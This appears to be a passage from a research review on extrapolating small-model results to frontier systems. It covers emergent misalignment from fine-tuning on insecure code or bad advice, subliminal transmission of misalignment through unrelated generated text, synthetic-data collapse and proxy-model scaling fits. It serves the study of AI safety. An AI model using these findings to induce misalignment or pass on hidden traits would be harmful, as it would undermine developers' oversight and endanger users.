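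Other work on small models has produced mixed results. Turner and colleagues (2025) created datasets of risky financial advice, bad medical advice and encouragement of extreme sports, and Domingues and colleagues cite their work as evidence that broad misalignment appears across model families and sizes. Dickson (2025) tested models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, and Schreiber and Goldstein report that its larger models tended to be less misaligned, with a correlation of −0.63. The result wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.07), and misalignment was low at every size.

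The composition of the training data can override any effect of size in this range. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on each of Turner and colleagues' three datasets, with ordinary chat data mixed in. Only one of the six models was clearly misaligned, at a rate of 18%, and the paper attributes this suppression to the chat data. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to reverse the misalignment from insecure code in GPT-4o.

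### Does size act through how well a model fits the data?

Larger models usually fit their training data more closely, so an apparent effect of size could come from the closer fit. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied how misalignment relates to training loss in two versions of Qwen2.5-32B and in Microsoft's Phi-4. In most cases, misalignment rose steadily as the logarithm of the training loss fell.

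They also trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, looking for one that would teach the advice without causing broad misalignment. None did to a useful degree. On 320 questions about harmful subjects, no run scored more than 1.5 points out of 100 higher on alignment than a run with higher training loss. The correlation between training loss and alignment score was 0.84 on these questions and about 0.5 on general user questions.

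This can be consistent with the early-stopping result, where models learned nearly the whole skill before they became misaligned. A skill score stops rising once a model reliably writes insecure code, but the training loss can keep falling as the model assigns higher probability to the training tokens. On a logarithmic scale, a fall in loss from 0.2 to 0.1 is as large as one from 0.8 to 0.4. Late training could therefore add a lot of misalignment and almost no skill.

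If this is right, a large model could end up more misaligned than a small one simply because the same number of steps takes it further. The timing in Schreiber and Goldstein's runs offers mixed support. DeepSeek-V3.1 was last safe at step 8, Llama-3.1-70B at step 28, and Qwen3-30B-Base at step 32. But DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, which is the same size as DeepSeek-V3.1, stayed safe until step 36.

Zhang and colleagues didn't vary size within a family, so their results make this explanation plausible but don't test it. A direct test would be to train several sizes of one family to the same loss on the same data and compare their alignment. The fit would explain the size trend if it disappeared in this test, but any remaining trend would have to come from something about large models themselves.

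### Subliminal learning

In the experiments so far, the training text is visibly bad. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can also pass on its traits, including misalignment, to another model through generated text unrelated to those traits. This effect, which they call subliminal learning, depends on the two models sharing a base model.

A small extension of the zero-gradient argument shows why a shared base could matter. Suppose that source and target both start from weights $\theta$, and that earlier fine-tuning has moved the source's weights by a small amount $\delta$, which gives it some trait. The source then writes text on an unrelated subject, and the target trains on it. To a first approximation, the target's average gradient is

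$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\theta+\delta}}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\right] \approx F\delta, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)^{\top}\right]$$

If $\delta$ is zero, this is ordinary self-generated data and the gradient vanishes. Otherwise, the part of the step that points along $\delta$ is

$$\delta^{\top}F\delta = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\left[\left(\delta^{\top}\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\right)^2\right] \ge 0$$

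Because an average of squares can't be negative, the target never moves away from the source's altered weights. It moves toward them whenever the alteration changes the probability of the text, whatever the text is about. Filtering out every mention of the trait wouldn't stop this, because the information lies in small shifts of probability across ordinary words.

This argument doesn't involve the number of parameters, so it gives no reason to expect large models to be immune. But it requires the model that writes the data and the model trained on it to start from the same weights, which models of different sizes can't do. It therefore applies when a developer fine-tunes a model, has it generate data, and trains a fresh copy of the original on the result, but not when a large model writes data for a small one, as in most distillation.

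Researchers dispute how general subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it, in its title, to LoRA, the fine-tuning method. If that is right, it would complicate any comparison of model sizes that uses the same LoRA settings throughout.

Comparisons of emergent misalignment could also be distorted when the model that writes the training data and the model trained on it share a base model. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to write bad advice and then trained GPT-4o on it. Open models trained on the same advice learn from text written by a different model, so a gap between them and GPT-4o might not come from size.

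Emergent misalignment doesn't require training on another model's text. Wang and colleagues also produced it with reinforcement learning, training OpenAI's o3-mini only on scores for its own answers. Zhang and colleagues used chemistry answers that people had posted on a Stack Exchange site. Training on the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and training on the most upvoted ones caused it to a lesser degree. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, however, human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

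## Can results from small models be extrapolated to frontier systems?

Frontier systems, the most capable models available at a given date, are usually of undisclosed size. The largest model in the repeated-training experiments above had 27 billion parameters, and the largest targets in the refusal experiments had 70 billion. Applying these results to a frontier system means predicting behavior at a size the experiments did not test. Researchers rely on small stand-ins, called proxy models, because few organizations can afford to train very large models many times to compare data sets.

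### What a sound extrapolation needs

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, treat such forecasts as a problem of causal inference. In their terms, the effect of generated data on an outcome $y$, such as perplexity or refusals, is a difference between two training runs. For a model with $N$ parameters, it is

$$\tau(N) = \mathbb{E}[y \mid \text{trained on generated data}, N] - \mathbb{E}[y \mid \text{control}, N]$$

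A controlled experiment on a small model can measure $\tau$ accurately at that size, but $\tau$ may be different at the size of interest. König and colleagues emphasize that no number of small runs can rule this out, so someone has to check the forecast at a larger scale. They add that a "scaling law" is usually a claim that results carry over between sizes, and it needs testing like any other claim.

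A sound extrapolation needs five things:

- Several sizes from one family, so that differences in architecture and pretraining data don't pass for effects of size. A curve with three unknown constants needs at least three sizes to fit it and a fourth to test it.
- A fixed recipe. The data must stay the same, while settings such as the learning rate should follow one stated rule at every size.
- Repeated runs with different random seeds, to show how much results vary by chance.
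- A measure that can still move at every size. If the small models already fail every item, a larger failure can't show up.
- A larger model that the experimenter leaves out of the fit and uses to test the prediction.

### A forecast from two sizes

In Schaffelder and Gatt's Llama experiment, fine-tuning on human-written answers raised the average harm score on direct requests by 1.93 points at 8 billion parameters and 0.90 at 70 billion. Fine-tuning on synthetic data barely changed this score at either size, so there is no trend to extrapolate. Schaffelder and Gatt lacked the computing power to test the 405-billion-parameter Llama, and they say that very large models might behave differently.

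Two simple curves pass exactly through both points. One is a straight line in the logarithm of size, and the other is a power law, with $N$ in billions:

$$1.93 - 1.093\,\log_{10}(N/8) \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1.93\,(N/8)^{-0.352}$$

| Parameters | Line in log size | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 2.92 | 4.01 |
| 8B (measured) | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| 24B | 1.41 | 1.31 |
| 70B (measured) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
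| 405B | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| 1,000B | −0.36 | 0.35 |

At 405 billion parameters, the line predicts almost no harm and the power law predicts a rise about half as large as the 70B's. At a trillion, the line predicts that training would make the model safer. A power law that levels off above zero could also fit both points and predict anything between 0.49 and 0.90 at 405 billion. Results from two model sizes aren't enough to distinguish between these curves.

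Testing a third model size would help decide between the two forecasts only if the size is well chosen. At 24 billion parameters, the forecasts differ by 0.10 points, which random variation could easily hide. At 1 billion, they differ by more than a point, but the power law predicts a rise of 4.01 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The largest possible rise on that scale is 4, so its limits would distort the comparison.

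Extrapolation also magnifies chance variation. If each measured rise has a standard deviation of 0.2 across seeds, the line's prediction at 405 billion parameters has a standard deviation of 0.40, about as large as the gap between the two forecasts.

The trend can reverse depending on which outcome is measured. On adversarial prompts, the same training raised the harm score by 0.78 points for the 8B model and 1.40 for the 70B, and extending a line through those values gives an increase of 1.90 at 405 billion parameters. Extrapolating from direct requests alone would instead suggest that the problem disappears in larger models.

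### A large test in pretraining

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, came much closer to meeting these conditions. They trained over 1,000 models from scratch, with 100 million to 3 billion parameters (excluding token embeddings) and up to 200 billion training tokens. The natural data was unfiltered web text from Common Crawl. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model wrote the synthetic data in three forms: web pages rewritten in clear, encyclopedic English, web pages rewritten as questions and answers, and new textbook-style chapters. In the main comparison, none, a third, two thirds or all of the training data was synthetic.

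In a test of the effect of model size, models were trained on 50 billion tokens. A curve fitted to those with up to 2 billion parameters predicted the loss of the 3-billion-parameter models with an average error of 0.30%. A similar test for the amount of data, extrapolating from 100 billion to 200 billion tokens, had an error of 0.41%.

The results contradict the simplest forecast from collapse theory, that any fixed share of synthetic data eventually makes a model worse. With larger amounts of data, models trained on one third rewritten pages and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Kang and colleagues saw no sign of degradation from rewritten pages at foreseeable scales. Textbook-style data did show patterns like those predicted for collapse. Models trained only on textbooks had notably higher loss than models trained on web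 text alone, and mixtures with two thirds textbooks also did worse. Mixtures with one third textbooks did better than web text alone, but only after about 20 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters.

As model size increased in the extrapolated curves, models trained only on rewritten pages fell behind those trained on web text, and the advantage of a one-third textbook share seemed to shrink. Kang and colleagues conclude that larger models tolerate a high share of synthetic data less well. This agrees with one part of the theory, which predicts that larger models amplify collapse when training tokens far outnumber parameters.

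The best data mixture for a small model could also be wrong for a larger one. Kang and colleagues trained about 400 further models to search for the best share of synthetic data. The best share stayed near 30% at every scale for encyclopedic rewrites. It fell from about 50% in the smaller runs toward 30% in the larger ones for question-and-answer rewrites, and rose from below 5% for synthetic textbooks. A developer who used the best mixture from the smallest run to train a large model would include too many questions and answers and too few textbooks.

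These comparisons vary the size of the target model. In a separate experiment, Kang and colleagues kept the target at 1 billion parameters and varied the model that wrote its training text, using Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The 8B model wrote better training text than the 3B, but the 70B was no better than the 8B, and its encyclopedic rewrites were consistently worse. They did not test whether a larger target would have benefited more from the 70B model's text.

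How far the curves can be trusted is another matter. The held-out test covers a step from 2 to 3 billion parameters, a factor of 1.5, but the forecasts run to 400 billion, 133 times the largest model trained. A good fit over the short step says little about the long one. Consider two invented loss curves, with $N$ in billions:

$$2 + 0.6\,N^{-0.3} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1.85 + 0.757\,N^{-0.25}$$

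They differ by less than 0.5% between 100 million and 3 billion parameters, but by almost 4% at 400 billion. That difference could easily reverse the ranking of two data mixtures. Kang and colleagues say that their trends need validation above 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens.

Part of their case against collapse theory relies on an even longer extrapolation, to the loss of an infinitely large model trained on infinite data. By this estimate, even textbook data alone would eventually beat web text, although it did notably worse in the actual runs. The estimate seems much weaker evidence than the measured speedup from mixing in rewritten pages.

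Two features of the design also complicate the comparison. Every model had the same peak learning rate, but the best rate usually falls as models grow, so the rate may have suited the larger models less well. Kang and colleagues also trained on unfiltered web pages but tested on encyclopedia articles, books, scientific papers and other collections, whereas the theory assumes that the real training data comes from the same distribution as the test data. Rewritten pages can therefore beat raw ones in this setting without contradicting the theory's claim about clean real data.

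Above all, the study concerns a single round of pretraining. It measured loss, not refusals or misalignment, and it didn't fine-tune a model that already had abilities it could lose. Results from one kind of training can mislead about the other. König and colleagues give the example of privacy researchers, who often fine-tune a model on private text for several passes to estimate the effect of one pass in pretraining. This tends to overstate how much private text a model leaks.

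### Do small models rank data sets correctly?

A developer choosing between data sets may only need to predict which one is better for a large model. This is easier than predicting the model's exact loss, and researchers have tested it more thoroughly.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 collections of text, with three seeds. They ranked the collections by average score on ten multiple-choice tests. The ranking at 150 million parameters matched the ranking at 1 billion for about 80% of the 300 pairs of collections, compared with 50% for guessing.

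Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting curves to results from several model sizes, and none beat ranking the collections at one small size with the same amount of compute. Fitted curves should in principle have an advantage, because they can predict that one collection will overtake another as models grow. The curves did cross often, but they found it hard to tell real crossings from noise. At 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation of accuracy between seeds could be as high as 2 percentage points.

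The learning rate can matter even more. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 did better when trained on one web collection than on a more strictly deduplicated version of it, but a slightly higher learning rate reversed that ranking for the same size of model.

A short calculation shows how this can happen. If a model takes one step of size $\eta$ along the training gradient $g$, its loss on the test data changes by approximately

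$$\Delta L \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{test}}\cdot g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{\top} H g$$

where $g_{\text{test}}$ is the gradient of the test loss and $H$ describes its curvature. The first term rewards data that points the model in the right direction, and the second penalizes steps that overshoot. Suppose data set A has the values 1 and 20 for $g_{\text{test}}\cdot g$ and $g^{\top}Hg$, and B has 0.8 and 10. A step of 0.01 lowers the loss by 0.0090 with A and 0.0075 with B, but a step of 0.06 lowers it by 0.024 with A and 0.030 with B.

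In their main test, Wang and colleagues compared 23 data sets on small models and on a larger GPT-2, tuning the larger model separately for each data set. The rank correlation between the small and large models was below 0.75 when the small models used standard learning rates, but exceeded 0.92 when they used rates usually 10 to 100 times lower. Lowering the rate is therefore useful for choosing pretraining data, though the largest target models had only 1 billion parameters and were trained on each text only once.

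Training small models at a very low learning rate may not suit a study of harm from fine-tuning. It removes most of the forgetting, as the experiments on low-perplexity tokens showed, and it also removed most of GPT-4o's misalignment from training on insecure code. A small model trained this way might rank data sets correctly by their benefits but not show the damage that normal training would do.

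*Olmix* (2026) found that models with at least 15 million parameters ranked data mixtures well for a 1-billion-parameter model, while models with 1 million were unreliable. But the best mixture can change with model size. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports that larger models do best with a larger share of knowledge-heavy text and smaller shares of mathematics and code.

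*Dynamic Proxy-Mixing* (2026) tested extrapolation from small models to a larger one in fine-tuning. A model that learns one set of instructions after another tends to forget the earlier ones, so developers replay some of the old data. The paper used small Pythia models to learn a policy for choosing what to replay, then applied that policy to Llama 3 8B.

| Outcome for Llama 3 8B | No policy (random replay) | Policy from Pythia 160M | Policy from Pythia 410M | Policy from Pythia 1.4B | Policy from Llama 3 8B itself |
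|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 57.6 | 63.8 | 66.9 | 67.5 | 68.1 |
| Forgetting | 20.0 | 11.7 | 8.6 | 7.8 | 7.1 |
| Relative cost | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 121 |

The policy for choosing data learned on the 410-million-parameter model achieved 89% of the accuracy gain from learning it on the 8B model, with about a fiftieth of the compute. It worked across two model families, which is encouraging. However, this doesn't show that small models can be used to predict how much the 8B model would forget, which is the kind of forecast needed for safety.

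### What changes between a small model and a frontier system

Some behaviors may appear only above a certain model size. If researchers had tested emergent misalignment from insecure code only on open models with up to 30 billion parameters, they might have concluded that size didn't matter and would have missed the consistent effect above 200 billion. König and colleagues point out that proxy models below such a threshold can't, by definition, show the behavior.

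An apparent threshold can also come from the measure. If a task requires ten correct tokens in a row, a model that gets each token right 80% of the time succeeds in 11% of attempts, while one that gets each right 95% of the time succeeds in 60%. Steady improvement in the underlying skill can therefore look like a jump in the score. Magnusson and colleagues found that the number of coding problems small models solved was almost useless for predicting which data would make larger models better at programming. Predictions based on the probability that the small models gave to correct solutions were right about 80% of the time. Experiments on misalignment could similarly measure the probability of a harmful answer, which might reveal a trend before the models produce any harmful answers.

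The same training settings can also have different effects at different model sizes. Schaffelder and Gatt used one learning rate for both Llamas. If the best rate is lower for larger models, theirs was higher relative to the best rate for the 70B than for the smaller model. Their LoRA rank of 16 had the opposite effect, since a fixed rank trains a smaller share of a larger model's parameters. Keeping that share constant would require doubling the rank whenever the width doubles. Testing both fixed and scaled ranks at each size, along with full fine-tuning where the budget allows, would show whether a trend comes from the model or from LoRA.

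Frontier systems also tend to have newer training recipes than the small models in published experiments. König and colleagues describe calendar time as a common source of confusion in comparisons of public models. Newer families need less computation to reach a given benchmark score, which may reflect better architectures or training data that increasingly resembles the benchmarks. Similarly, if a large model from 2026 keeps its refusals better than a small one from 2024, improved safety training could be the reason rather than its size.

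For mixture-of-experts models, a forecast also depends on whether it uses total or active parameters. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the power law from the two Llamas predicts a rise in harm of 0.41 points using its 671 billion total parameters and 1.13 points using its 37 billion active ones. Both Llamas are dense models, so we can't use their results to determine which count is right.

Reinforcement learning also makes small and large models harder to compare. In supervised fine-tuning, an experimenter can give both models the same text. In reinforcement learning, each model trains on its own answers, so the data changes with its ability. With a pass-or-fail reward, the variance that a model can learn from is $s(1-s)$, where $s$ is its success rate. This is 0.02 for a model that succeeds 2% of the time, 0.25 at 50% and 0.01 at 99%. A medium-sized model can therefore learn a great deal from tasks that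 are almost useless for training a small model or a very capable one.

The harm from fine-tuning on synthetic data may also carry over differently to frontier systems. Chen and colleagues found that a model trained on fresh answers forgot much less than one trained on a fixed set. Schaffelder and Gatt used only supervised fine-tuning with LoRA and leave open whether their results apply to reinforcement learning.

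### Would capability be a better measure than size?

Parameter count is an indirect measure of what a model can do. A newer small model may outperform an older one several times its size, and the two 70-billion-parameter Llamas in the insecure-code experiment responded very differently to the same data. Results from such models might follow a single trend if plotted against capability, measured by benchmark scores or by loss on human text. This would also allow comparisons with systems whose size is secret.

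The evidence is strongest for the source model. In the distillation law by Busbridge and colleagues, the source's loss determines its value to the target, and its parameter count has no further effect. The experiment on long and short reasoning traces is a rough test for targets, and in it parameter count perfectly separated the models that did better with long traces from those that did worse.

Mathematical ability, measured by the score after training on short traces, was worse than parameter count at separating the models that gained from long traces from those that lost. Llama 8B scored 31.5 and gained 3.7 points from long traces, while the 3-billion-parameter Qwen scored 43.4 and lost 3.1. Among the largest models, ability was the better predictor of how much a model gained. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen had the highest score and gained 13.7 points, compared with 3.9 for the 70-billion-parameter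 Llama. Ten models are too few to settle the question, but the results suggest that capability should be considered alongside parameter count.

Capability is also an imperfect measure. Benchmarks saturate, and training data that resembles a benchmark raises the score without a matching gain on other tasks. A model's mathematics score may be a poor predictor of how firmly it refuses harmful requests, so its refusal rate before fine-tuning would probably be more informative for that outcome. A frontier system is by definition near the top of any capability scale, so a forecast based on capability would still extrapolate beyond the models tested.

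### What developers disclose

König and colleagues report that developers routinely keep the parameter counts of proprietary models secret, and that even developers of open-weight models often don't disclose their pretraining data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an annual assessment of developers, found that companies were most opaque about training data, training computation, and the use and impact of their flagship models. They were more willing to publish evaluations of capabilities and risks. New laws may change what companies disclose, according to the index.

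OpenAI published total and active parameter counts for its open-weight gpt-oss models but not for GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein had to use an outside estimate in their analysis of misalignment. Even if the power law from the two Llamas were exactly right, a tenfold uncertainty about a system's size would make the predicted harm uncertain by a factor of 2.2.

Some developers of open-weight models have described their generated data in detail and compared models of different sizes trained on it, as Meta did for Llama 3 and DeepSeek did for its six distilled models. Both comparisons measured ability, but not how refusals or misalignment change with size. Newer systems have since overtaken both developers' models.

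### The case for small models, and its limits

The advantage of small models is that researchers can change one thing, keep everything else fixed, and repeat the run. König and colleagues note that comparing existing large models avoids extrapolation but gives up this control, because their developers changed many things at once. According to Wang and colleagues, data teams at frontier companies routinely use small models to decide on pretraining data. Those companies can afford larger tests than anyone else, so their reliance on small models suggests that such models are useful for choosing pretraining data.

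Extrapolation from small models has also succeeded in some demanding tests. König and colleagues cite earlier work in which DeepSeek accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs that used a thousandth of the computation. Such forecasts work best for pretraining loss, which changes smoothly with model size, as long as the mix of training data stays the same.

Skeptics can reply that success in predicting pretraining loss is weak support for a forecast about safety after fine-tuning. Refusals and misalignment, the outcomes of most concern in fine-tuning, can change abruptly and depend on safety training that differs between developers. Fine-tuning also changes the training data by design.

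The usefulness of a small-model experiment also depends on its result. If fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on its own answers weakens its refusals, developers of larger models have a specific risk to test for, even if they can't predict how large the effect will be. Finding no effect is much weaker evidence that larger models are safe from it, because the effect could appear only at larger sizes.

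A well-funded group could afford a direct test, though it would be expensive. Researchers could fine-tune models of 1, 3, 8 and 24 billion parameters on generated data and, separately, on a control set, with three seeds each. They would then publish a forecast of the results at 405 billion parameters before training two models of that size, one on each dataset. If cost is proportional to parameters and the amount of data stays the same, the two large runs would cost about four times as much as the 24 small runs together.
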